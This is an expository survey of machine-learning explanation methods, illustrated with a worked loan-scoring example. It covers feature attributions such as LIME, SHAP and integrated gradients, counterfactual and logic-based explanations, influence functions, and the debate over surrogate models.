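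Ann has only two components to switch off, so we can list every copy instead of sampling. With both components she scores 90, with income alone 30, with the record alone 20 and with neither 0. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives 50 to income and 40 to the record. If each component switched off cuts a copy's weight to a third, the sum gives them 60 and 50. As the weights concentrate on Ann herself, the answer approaches 70 and 60, the same as gradient times input. The choice of σ can therefore move each number by up to 20 points, and Ann's question does not determine σ.

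LIME's simple model may not reproduce the score it is explaining. With equal weights, it has a constant of −10 and predicts 80 for Ann instead of 90. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum when a model is strongly curved near the case, and they suggest reporting how well the fit matches the model's outputs. They also note that the chosen components may be unable to express the real reason. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which a list of patches cannot describe. Random sampling adds variation too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such sources of uncertainty in LIME.

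### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. If the members join one at a time, each receives the amount that their joining adds to the total. This amount depends on the order in which they join, so a member's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

For Ann, the method starts from an applicant with none of the three things and adds her inputs one by one. If income comes first, it adds 30 and the record then adds 60. If the record comes first, it adds 20 and income then adds 70. Averaging gives 50 for income and 40 for the record. Savings adds nothing because Ann has none. The attributions total 90, with the 40-point bonus split equally between income and the record.

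In general, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in a set *S* are present, and let *n* be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

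The usual argument for this formula is that no other satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total being divided.
- Symmetry: inputs that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the total is a weighted sum of two others, so are the values.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It used a slightly different set of requirements: the attributions plus a base value must equal the output; an absent input must get zero; and if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's attribution must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. The paper also showed that LIME's fitting procedure would produce Shapley values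 if it had no complexity penalty and used particular weights, which are infinite for the copies with every input on or every input off. For Ann, these infinite weights force the fit to pass exactly through 90 and 0, and the attributions are again 50 and 40.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Software either samples some of the orders or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. The approach is still in use. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), for example, uses Shapley values for attribution and gives Lundberg and Lee's properties as the reason.

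### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients for networks, where gradients are cheap and the number of inputs is large. Instead of calculating the gradient only at the case itself, one moves in a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*, adding up the gradient along the way. The attribution of input *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ′*) × ∫ ∂*f*(*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

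On the way from (0,0,0) to Ann, income and record both equal *t*. The rate for income is 30 + 40*t*, which averages 50 over the path, and the rate for the record is 20 + 40*t*, which averages 40. These averages equal the Shapley values. In practice, software adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

| Method, applied to Ann | Income | Record | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 70 | 60 | 40 | no meaning |
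| Gradient times input | 70 | 60 | 0 | 130 |
| Shapley values from (0,0,0) | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0,0) | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Either of the last two from (1,0,0) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, because integrating a function's slope along a path recovers its change. This property, called completeness, corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. Integrating along the path also solves the problem of an output that levels off, since the path crosses the part where the output was still rising.

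The two methods don't always agree. Suppose a score is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the score stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline, whichever changes first. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

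They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients were special, claiming that only methods that add up gradients along some path satisfy a certain list of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric inputs alike. Later papers gave counterexamples to both steps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with extra axioms. One requires that no attribution be negative if no input lowers the output at any stage of moving from the baseline to the case. Another requires that changing an input's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave its attribution unchanged. Integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies the stronger lists, but a user now has to accept more axioms.

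### A baseline is a contrast case

The last row of the table differs from the two rows above it only in its baseline, (1,0,0), which matches Ben's inputs. Compared with Ben, Ann's income contributes nothing because he has it too, and her record accounts for the whole 60-point difference. This is the right answer to why Ann scored more than Ben. With the zero baseline, the contributions explain why she scored more than someone with nothing. A baseline is therefore a numerical version of the contrast case in theories of why-questions.

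The choice of baseline matters even more for Ben. With the zero baseline, his only non-zero attribution is +30 for income. This is useless for explaining why the lender refused him, because it covers only the factor in his favour. With Ann as the baseline, his record gets −60. If the baseline is an applicant who has all three things and scores 130, his record gets −60 and his lack of savings gets −40. All these attributions are correct, and each satisfies every axiom above.

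Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. A black baseline is sensible for a bright object on a dark background, but the formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets zero attribution however much the network depends on its being black. It also isn't clear what a complete absence of signal would be for a loan applicant, since an income of zero is very informative.

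Many implementations avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over a group. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed that the resulting Shapley values are the average of those obtained by using each group member as the baseline, so they explain why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gave for the group. In their example, a removal firm's model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, the usual average over all applicants gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model requires both. These values are reasonable for comparing him with typical applicants, most of whom are also men. They would badly mislead someone checking the model for sex discrimination, who should compare him with women who lift well.

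### What it means to remove an input

Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when some inputs are absent, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so other values have to replace the absent ones. One option, often called marginal, is to use values from other people, ignoring the inputs that remain. The conditional option uses values only from people who share the remaining inputs. Chen and colleagues called the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

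Merrick and Taly applied both rules to a second model, which hires every man and does not use lifting ability. In their data, all good lifters are men. Under the conditional rule, learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, because it reveals that the person is a man. Sex and lifting ability therefore get 0.05 each. The marginal rule gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. The conditional attributions would wrongly suggest that the model bases half its decision on lifting ability.

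Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect on real data. Their model, fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that if each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, the first one revealed identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives all ten inputs equal credit, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

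The dummy axiom applies to *v*, the function that gives an output for each set of inputs, and not to the model *f*. Under the conditional rule, *v* also depends on correlations in the data, so an input that *f* ignores can still change *v* and receive credit without violating the axiom. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but calculated it by assuming that inputs were independent, which amounts to using the marginal rule. Two programs can therefore produce different attributions for the same model even if both are described as computing the unique fair one.

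Because the marginal rule fills in missing inputs without regard to the others, it can create cases that never occur, such as a retired applicant aged 20, and a model's output for such a case may be arbitrary. This still seems the smaller of the two problems when the explanation is for a refused applicant.

### The impossibility theorem

Without her record, Ann would have scored 30, as Ben did. Someone who reads that the record contributed 40 of her 90 points will probably infer that she would have scored 50 without it. That inference would have been right if the lender's formula had been 50*I* + 40*R* + 40*S*, and Ann's attributions would have been the same. The reader can't tell from the attributions which of the two formulas the lender uses.

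*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at a baseline, or minus its average output over a group of baselines. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP, because correlations between inputs can move credit from one function's input to another's.

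Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test between two claims about the model, for example "a little more savings would raise this score" and "a little more savings would lower it". The user sees the attributions but not the model, and applies some rule to choose between the claims. The rule has one success rate when the first claim is true and another when the second is true. A user who ignores the attributions and picks the first claim with probability *p* has success rates of *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can guarantee a higher total.

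The proof builds two models that give the same attributions but make different claims true. Suppose savings can now be any amount and add points separately from the other inputs. Model A gives 8 points for every £1,000. Model B gives 20 points per £1,000 up to £3,000 and then takes away 10 points for every further £1,000. Under either model, an applicant with £5,000 gets 40 points for savings, and an applicant with no savings gets none. Linearity lets us consider the savings function alone, and completeness then fixes its attribution at 40 in both models. But more savings would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. A rule that answers "raise" with probability *p* when the attribution is 40 is right with probability *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B.

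The same construction works when the baseline is an average over a group. One keeps the function the same near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the average has the required value. The class of models must be flexible enough to allow this, and neural networks easily are. The result applies to several uses of attributions, including advising people on how to change a decision and checking whether a model relies on an input it should ignore.

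The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that attributions mislead about every model. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, they are a good guide to what a change would do, though a user who knew the model had that form would hardly need them. A defender of integrated gradients can also reply that 40 correctly answers a different question, namely how many points the applicant gained by having £5,000 rather than nothing. That is true, so the theorem only counts against using attributions to infer what would happen for inputs close to the applicant's. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. They are 8 for model A and −10 for model B, which distinguishes the two models, but only for small changes.

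Bilodeau and colleagues also propose stating the task first and then querying the model directly, which answers one specific question rather than producing a general-purpose ranking of inputs. To find out whether more savings would help, one can run the model again with £5,100. To test a claim about a range of changes, one can sample many altered inputs and calculate how often the score rises. A statistical guarantee can take around 20,000 evaluations, which is trivial for a loan formula but requires a lot of computation for a large language model.

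### Replies and extensions since 2025

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the axioms are too restrictive. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom, and small changes to the model change the method's attributions only slightly. The paper proves that when the model is smooth and nearly straight, any such method gives roughly the same answer as gradient times input (measured from the baseline). The gap between the two answers depends on how quickly the model's slopes change. In Ann's case, the 40-point bonus makes the slopes change, and the gap is 20 points for each input (50 instead of 70, and 40 instead of 60). The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, whose examples depend on models that bend sharply.

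This approach keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. It starts with very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, chooses attributions for those, and builds other models by adding them together. One natural choice is to make an input's attribution the average output over all possible values of the other inputs. Ann's income would then get 80 and her record 75, with no baseline and no requirement that the numbers add up to 90. Other choices reproduce several existing methods. The choice is still arbitrary, but the framework makes it easier to see.

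Another problem arises when two inputs carry almost the same information, because training can produce two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the first input and the other mainly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete in this case, where "complete" means that it ranks one input in every pair above the other. A faithful ranking must order the two inputs differently for the two models, while a stable ranking must order them the same way. One solution is to give up completeness by allowing ties. The result matters to a lender who retrains its model every month and wants to give applicants consistent explanations, but it doesn't affect Ben's question about the one model used to refuse him.

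Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what anyone can infer from a method that meets its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's requirements, and they agree about Ann.

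### What axioms can establish

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find a decisive experiment. If blanking out the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the score, the attributions may be right, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. Axioms avoid this problem because a single counterexample shows that a method violates one. They gave counterexamples for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer. Both can give different attributions for two networks with the same output for every input.

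Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants explained. A method that must treat such networks alike can faithfully explain what a model does, but not how it does it. That is fine for Ben but of little use to an engineer who wants to know how a network works. One can prove what follows from this axiom, but not that it should be adopted.

The same applies to dividing the 40-point bonus. Shapley's axioms give 20 points each to income and record, which would be fair among business partners who contributed equally. But no fact about the lender's model makes 20 of those points belong to income. One could instead report 30 for income, 20 for the record and 40 for the combination, which would also have shown that Ann would score 30 without her clean record. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients don't address such interactions. Interactions among three inputs are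 easy to list, but thirty inputs have 435 pairs and over a billion possible combinations, so a readable list has to merge some or leave them out.

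## Explanations by comparison with other cases

A feature attribution divides up the score of a single case. Other methods explain an output by relating it to other cases. For Ben, these may be invented applicants who differ slightly from him, all applicants who share certain facts with him, or the past borrowers whose records the lender used to build its model.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

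Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have needed to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They were writing about European data protection law and wanted an explanation that didn't require the lender to describe how its model works.

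In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the model gave output *p* because certain inputs had certain values, and that it would have given *p′* if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. To find it, software looks for the altered input *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f* is the model, *x* the original input, *y′* the desired output and *d* a measure of distance. The left-hand term penalises missing the desired output, and *d* penalises moving away from the real case. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. Training adjusts the weights while the data stay fixed, whereas this search adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed, so the same optimisation software can do both.

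For Ben, let approval be 1 and refusal 0, and let *d* be the number of inputs changed. The formula's value is λ if he is left as he is, 1 if he is given either savings or a clean record, and 2 if he is given both. Once λ is above 1, the search changes one input, but savings (70 points) and a clean record (90 points) have the same value in the formula, and both explanations are true.

The choice of distance can greatly affect which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search set race to values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although only 0 (white) and 1 (black) had a meaning. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual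 had an earlier grade average of −1.6. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance.

They recommended dividing the absolute change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and adding up the results. This favours changing only a few inputs. (It doesn't suit yes-or-no inputs like Ben's, for which the median absolute deviation is normally zero.) With this distance, grades stayed the same and the exam score changed. For both black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals, from the same network, didn't change race. So if a counterfactual doesn't mention race, an auditor still can't conclude that the model ignores it.

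With photographs, a similar search tends to find tiny changes to many pixels, which people can barely see but which completely change the label. The altered images are called adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues suggest that they are not quite like real images, and conclude that a counterfactual case must be possible as well as close to the original.

### From a counterfactual to advice

Advice on how to obtain a different decision is called recourse, and a counterfactual is actionable if the person can make the change it describes. Software for recourse searches only for changes the person can make, which in Ben's case means changes to his savings. The counterfactual about missed payments may still be useful to him, because if his bank reported them by mistake, he can ask for a correction. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals, found by starting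 the search from different random points.

The definition holds all other inputs constant, but a real action often changes several at once. If Ben can save only by taking a lower-paid job, for example, the lender will refuse him again. Ignoring how one input affects another can also make advice too demanding. An applicant with none of the three things needs two of them to get the loan, so a search that treats inputs as independent will recommend two separate changes. But a better-paid job is enough if it lets the applicant build up savings.

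Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating inputs as independent. They argued that this is sensible when people use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain. This is a good defence when someone is contesting a decision, because correcting one entry in a file doesn't alter the others, but it is much weaker when someone is deciding what to do next. Karimi, who wants all explanation to rest on causal models, describes the alternative calculation in three steps: infer the person's background conditions from what happened, set the chosen variable to its new value, and work out the consequences. When the full causal model isn't available, Karimi recommends using a partial one and testing how much the answers change when it is slightly wrong.

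Even a good causal model of Ben's life wouldn't guarantee the loan. If the lender raised the passing score to 75 while he was saving, his 70 points would no longer be enough.

### Facts that guarantee a decision

Logic-based explanation looks for facts that were enough for the decision. Let *v* be the person's inputs. A set of inputs *X* is a sufficient reason if it meets two conditions:

- Every possible case *x* that has the same values as *v* for the inputs in *X* gets the same decision as *v*.
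- No input can be dropped from *X* without breaking the first condition.

Papers in this field call such a set an abductive explanation. It is minimal in that every member is needed, though another sufficient reason may have fewer members.

Ben's sufficient reason is "no clean record and no savings". An applicant with neither scores 30 with a high income and 0 with a low one, so the lender refuses either way. Both facts are needed, because an applicant with Ben's income and either a clean record or savings would get the loan. No other set of Ben's inputs guarantees refusal and includes only facts that are needed.

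One can also derive Ben's sufficient reason from the counterfactuals. A set of inputs is a minimal change if altering all of them can reverse the decision and altering only some of them cannot. Ben has two minimal changes, {record} and {savings}. A hitting set shares at least one member with each minimal change, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave a set that no longer does so. The only minimal hitting set here is {record, savings}, which is Ben's sufficient reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes. The minimal changes are also exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

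If a set of inputs shares no member with some minimal change, one could make that change while holding the whole set fixed. This would reverse the decision, so the set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, altering some of the inputs outside it reverses the decision, and those inputs contain a minimal change that shares no member with the set. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets, which share at least one input with every minimal change, and the smallest sufficient sets are the smallest hitting sets.

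### Do Shapley values mislead about relevance?

Ben's Shapley values from the zero baseline are 30 for income and 0 for the other two inputs. They explain his score of 30 points but not his refusal. His sufficient reason consists of the two inputs with values of 0, so a reader who took the Shapley values as reasons for the refusal would wrongly attribute it to his income instead of those two inputs.

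Huang and Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that this kind of mismatch makes Shapley values unfit for explanation. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason or, equivalently, to at least one minimal change. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that for some models, Shapley values rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. The paper used the version of Shapley values that fills in missing inputs by averaging over all possible cases.

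Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output and changing the second makes no difference, yet the first gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. The average output over all four cases is 0.75, so learning the first input before the second raises the expected output by 0.25. Learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, which cancels the increase.

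*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one case had an irrelevant input with a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. But each function has 16 cases, and the problem occurred in about 10% of all cases. An irrelevant input had the largest value in only 0.2% of cases. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examined two published decision trees. In one, which makes a diagnosis from signs such as neck stiffness and vomiting, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases. In the other, which classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened in 82 of 486.

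One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that no useful meaning of "importance" could give the highest value to an input that plays no part in keeping or changing the decision. They also point out that, according to an influential early paper on Shapley explanations, any input with no influence should get a contribution of zero. But that rule covers inputs that never have any influence, and an input that is irrelevant to one decision may matter in others. Even in Ben's case, "irrelevant" has a narrow meaning. His income isn't part of the reason for the refusal, but savings would get him the loan only because his income is high. With savings and a low income, he would score 40.

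Another reply, using a baseline instead of an average, fails in the two-input example. With both inputs at 0 as the baseline, the first input gets 0.5 and the second gets 1, so the irrelevant input still gets the higher score. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their early experiments baselines produced even more such cases.

Defenders of SHAP also cite its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one who points to discoveries published in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that the main conclusions of work based on SHAP need to be reassessed. Their counterexamples refute any claim that a high Shapley value guarantees relevance to a decision, but they don't refute a study that used SHAP for another purpose, such as finding which measurements affect a risk score on average.

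The critics now blame the function that assigns a value to each set of inputs, rather than Shapley's formula itself (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*). Instead of using the average output, they give a set the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Ben's record and savings then get one half each, and his income gets 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each database entry contributes to a query's answer, suggests other Shapley-based measures that might also avoid the problem.

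Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under the corrected scores and under SHAP, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers and 0.0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. The results show that the two methods disagree, but not which is better, because the corrected scores were designed to match relevance. Two reasonable rankings of a digit image's 784 pixels could also easily have different top fives. One drawback of the corrected scores is that they no longer show whether an input counted for or against the applicant.

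### The cost of exact reasons

A simple way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the inputs and try dropping each in turn, keeping it only if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it. For Ben, this drops income and keeps the other two inputs. Checking the guarantee is difficult because it must hold for every combination of values the dropped inputs could take, and there are usually far too many to try individually.

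The structure of some models makes the check fast. In a decision tree, one only needs to look at the branches that end in a different decision. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that one can find all the minimal changes for a tree in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. No such limit holds for listing all the sufficient reasons.

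For neural networks, researchers translate the network into logical or arithmetical constraints and use a solver to search for a case that breaks the guarantee. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the minimal changes and computing a smallest hitting set of them is often faster than looking for the smallest sufficient reason directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can manage it in practice.

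*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies a weaker guarantee, where a set of inputs has to fix the decision only with at least a chosen probability. If all combinations are equally likely, "no savings" alone gives a 75% chance of refusal, so it would count as a reason if the chosen probability were 75% or lower. For complex models, the software for corrected Shapley scores instead checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. This is fast, but the guarantee may fail for a case outside the sample.

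An exact guarantee can also be too strict. If it covers combinations that never occur in real life, the reason may have to include extra facts just to rule them out.

### Training cases

The lender could also point to past loans. Suppose it fitted its points to the records of earlier borrowers. To measure how much one of them affected Ben's score, it could delete that record, train the model again and compare the scores, but doing this for every record would be very expensive. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If a model with weights θ minimises its average error over *n* training cases, removing case *z* changes its output for *x* by approximately

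(1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the error on *z* with respect to the weights, and shows which way training on *z* moved them. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, which measures how sharply the error on the other cases would rise if the weights changed. ∇*f*(*x*) converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the output.

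The simplest model predicts the same default rate for everyone. If two of ten past borrowers defaulted, least squares gives a rate of 20%. The formula estimates that removing one defaulter would lower this rate by (1 − 0.2)/10, or 8 percentage points. Retraining without that borrower gives one default in nine, or 11.1%, a fall of 8.9 points. The estimate is reasonable and improves as the number of cases grows.

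The formula is harder to apply to deep networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the error surface around it is bowl-shaped, and neither is usually true. The number of entries in *H* is the square of the number of weights, so software has to approximate *H*. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported in 2020 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless applied approximate influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023.

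Even exact results can mislead. If the training data contain ten nearly identical borrowers, removing any one of them may barely change the model, even though removing all ten would change it greatly. Mislabelled and unusual records also tend to have large gradients, so they can appear influential for many applicants. Finding these records helps an engineer clean the data but does little to explain why Ben was refused.

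A simpler approach is to show similar cases. In a nearest-neighbour model, which decides by a vote among the most similar past cases, those cases are the basis of the decision. For any other model, whoever writes the explanation chooses the similarity measure. If similarity is the number of matching inputs, Ben's three nearest neighbours are the applicant with nothing, Ann, and the applicant with a high income and savings. The lender approved two of the three, so a list of neighbours would make his refusal look like a mistake. Showing him only the approved neighbours would work better, but they are the same cases as his two counterfactuals.

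Typical cases can summarise a whole group. In the Bayesian Case Model, which Karimi lists among interpretable models, representative cases are part of the model itself. Cases picked after a model is built may hide the exceptions. For example, the typical refused applicant might well have a low income, but Ben doesn't.

Research on training cases remains a small part of explainable AI. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues still listed training cases among the main types of post hoc explanation, but only 2% of the papers they surveyed were about this type. The survey covered papers from 2023 and 2024 whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", so it may have missed work described in other terms.

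### What the definitions leave open

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | The distance and the changes to allow |
| Sufficient reason | Which facts guaranteed it? | The cases that count as possible |
| Influence function | Which past cases shaped the output? | Whether to remove cases singly or in groups |
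| Similar or typical case | What does this case resemble? | The measure of similarity |

Once someone has made these choices, a computer can check whether an explanation meets the definition, but several explanations may meet it. Any two of the three facts guarantee the loan, so each pair is a sufficient reason for approval, and the applicant who has all three has three such reasons. All three reasons are true, minimal and equally long, so the definition gives no basis for choosing which one to tell the applicant.

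## Arguments and proofs about simplified explanations of complex models

A counterfactual or a sufficient reason explains one decision. An auditor who wants an explanation of a whole network often gets a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's outputs. (LIME also fits a surrogate, but only for inputs near a single case.) A surrogate for a complicated model will normally be wrong about some inputs, so its value depends on whether something partly false can still be a good explanation.

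### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should not rely on such explanations where the stakes are high. The argument has five steps:

1. If an explanation matched the original model on every input, the two would be equivalent.
2. People could then use the explanation and discard the original.
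3. So an explanation that leaves the original model necessary must be wrong about some inputs.
4. Anyone who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the explanation in a particular case, and so can't trust the model either.
5. For decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should therefore use an interpretable model, which is its own explanation.

A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time, for example, gives a wrong account of one case in ten.

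Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record, which correlate with race. Even if such a model had no input for race, a surrogate that used race could imitate it fairly well, and would imply that a defendant got a high score for being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a weighted sum that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be a weighted sum, so this surrogate can't show which inputs COMPAS uses.

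### A surrogate for the lender's model

The lender's formula is 30*I* + 20*R* + 40*IR* + 40*S*. If all eight applicants count equally, the weighted sum of the three inputs that fits it best is

−10 + 50*I* + 40*R* + 40*S*.

| High income | Clean record | Savings | Model's score | Surrogate's score | Decision from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | refuse |
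| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | refuse (Ben) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 80 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 80 | approve (Ann) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 130 | 120 | approve |

The surrogate matches the model on every decision, but each of its scores is off by 10 points. It also omits the interaction between income and record. It gives every applicant 40 points for a clean record, whereas the model gives 20 to an applicant on a low income and 60 to one on a high income. The surrogate ranks Ben above the applicant who has only savings, but the model ranks him below. If the lender raised the approval threshold to 65, the surrogate and the model would produce different decisions for the applicant with a clean record and savings.

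Whether Rudin's third step applies therefore depends on whether the surrogate has to match the lender's decisions or the scores behind them. The surrogate matches the decisions perfectly, so Rudin would say the lender should use it and drop the original formula, but its account of the scores is wrong for everyone.

The argument also assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. "With savings you would have scored 70" is much simpler than the formula and entirely true. Rudin objects that partial explanations can leave out too much. The paper includes two saliency maps of the same photograph, one showing where a network found evidence of a Siberian husky and the other showing where it found evidence of a flute. The maps are almost identical, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

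*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) informally conjectures that if a model has useful local explanations for all data points, the model must already be simple. Whether this is true depends largely on what "simple" means. A decision tree that applies up to 20 yes-or-no tests to each applicant can have over a million endpoints. Nobody could understand the whole tree at once, but each applicant's path through it is an exact explanation with at most 20 conditions. Rudin mentions large logical models of this kind that have a small explanation for every case. A defender of the conjecture could still call the tree simple because each decision takes at most 20 steps.

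### Useful falsehoods in science

Defenders of surrogates reply that scientists often use explanations that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. Biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. These deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to follow and remove influences that would obscure the one of interest. A surrogate may do the same for a network. LIME, for instance, gives zero weight to inputs that hardly matter for cases close to the one being explained. On this view, a surrogate can help people understand a network even though its calculation differs from the network's and its output sometimes does too.

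Páez accepts Rudin's premise that surrogates are always false and concludes that they are not explanations, because an explanation has to be true. But Páez still values them as "true enough" aids to understanding, and so disagrees little in practice with the defenders of surrogates. One of Páez's main examples is a short list of rules for predicting strokes. Its designers fitted it directly to patient data, not to another model's outputs, so it is an interpretable model and its success is not evidence that false surrogates are useful.

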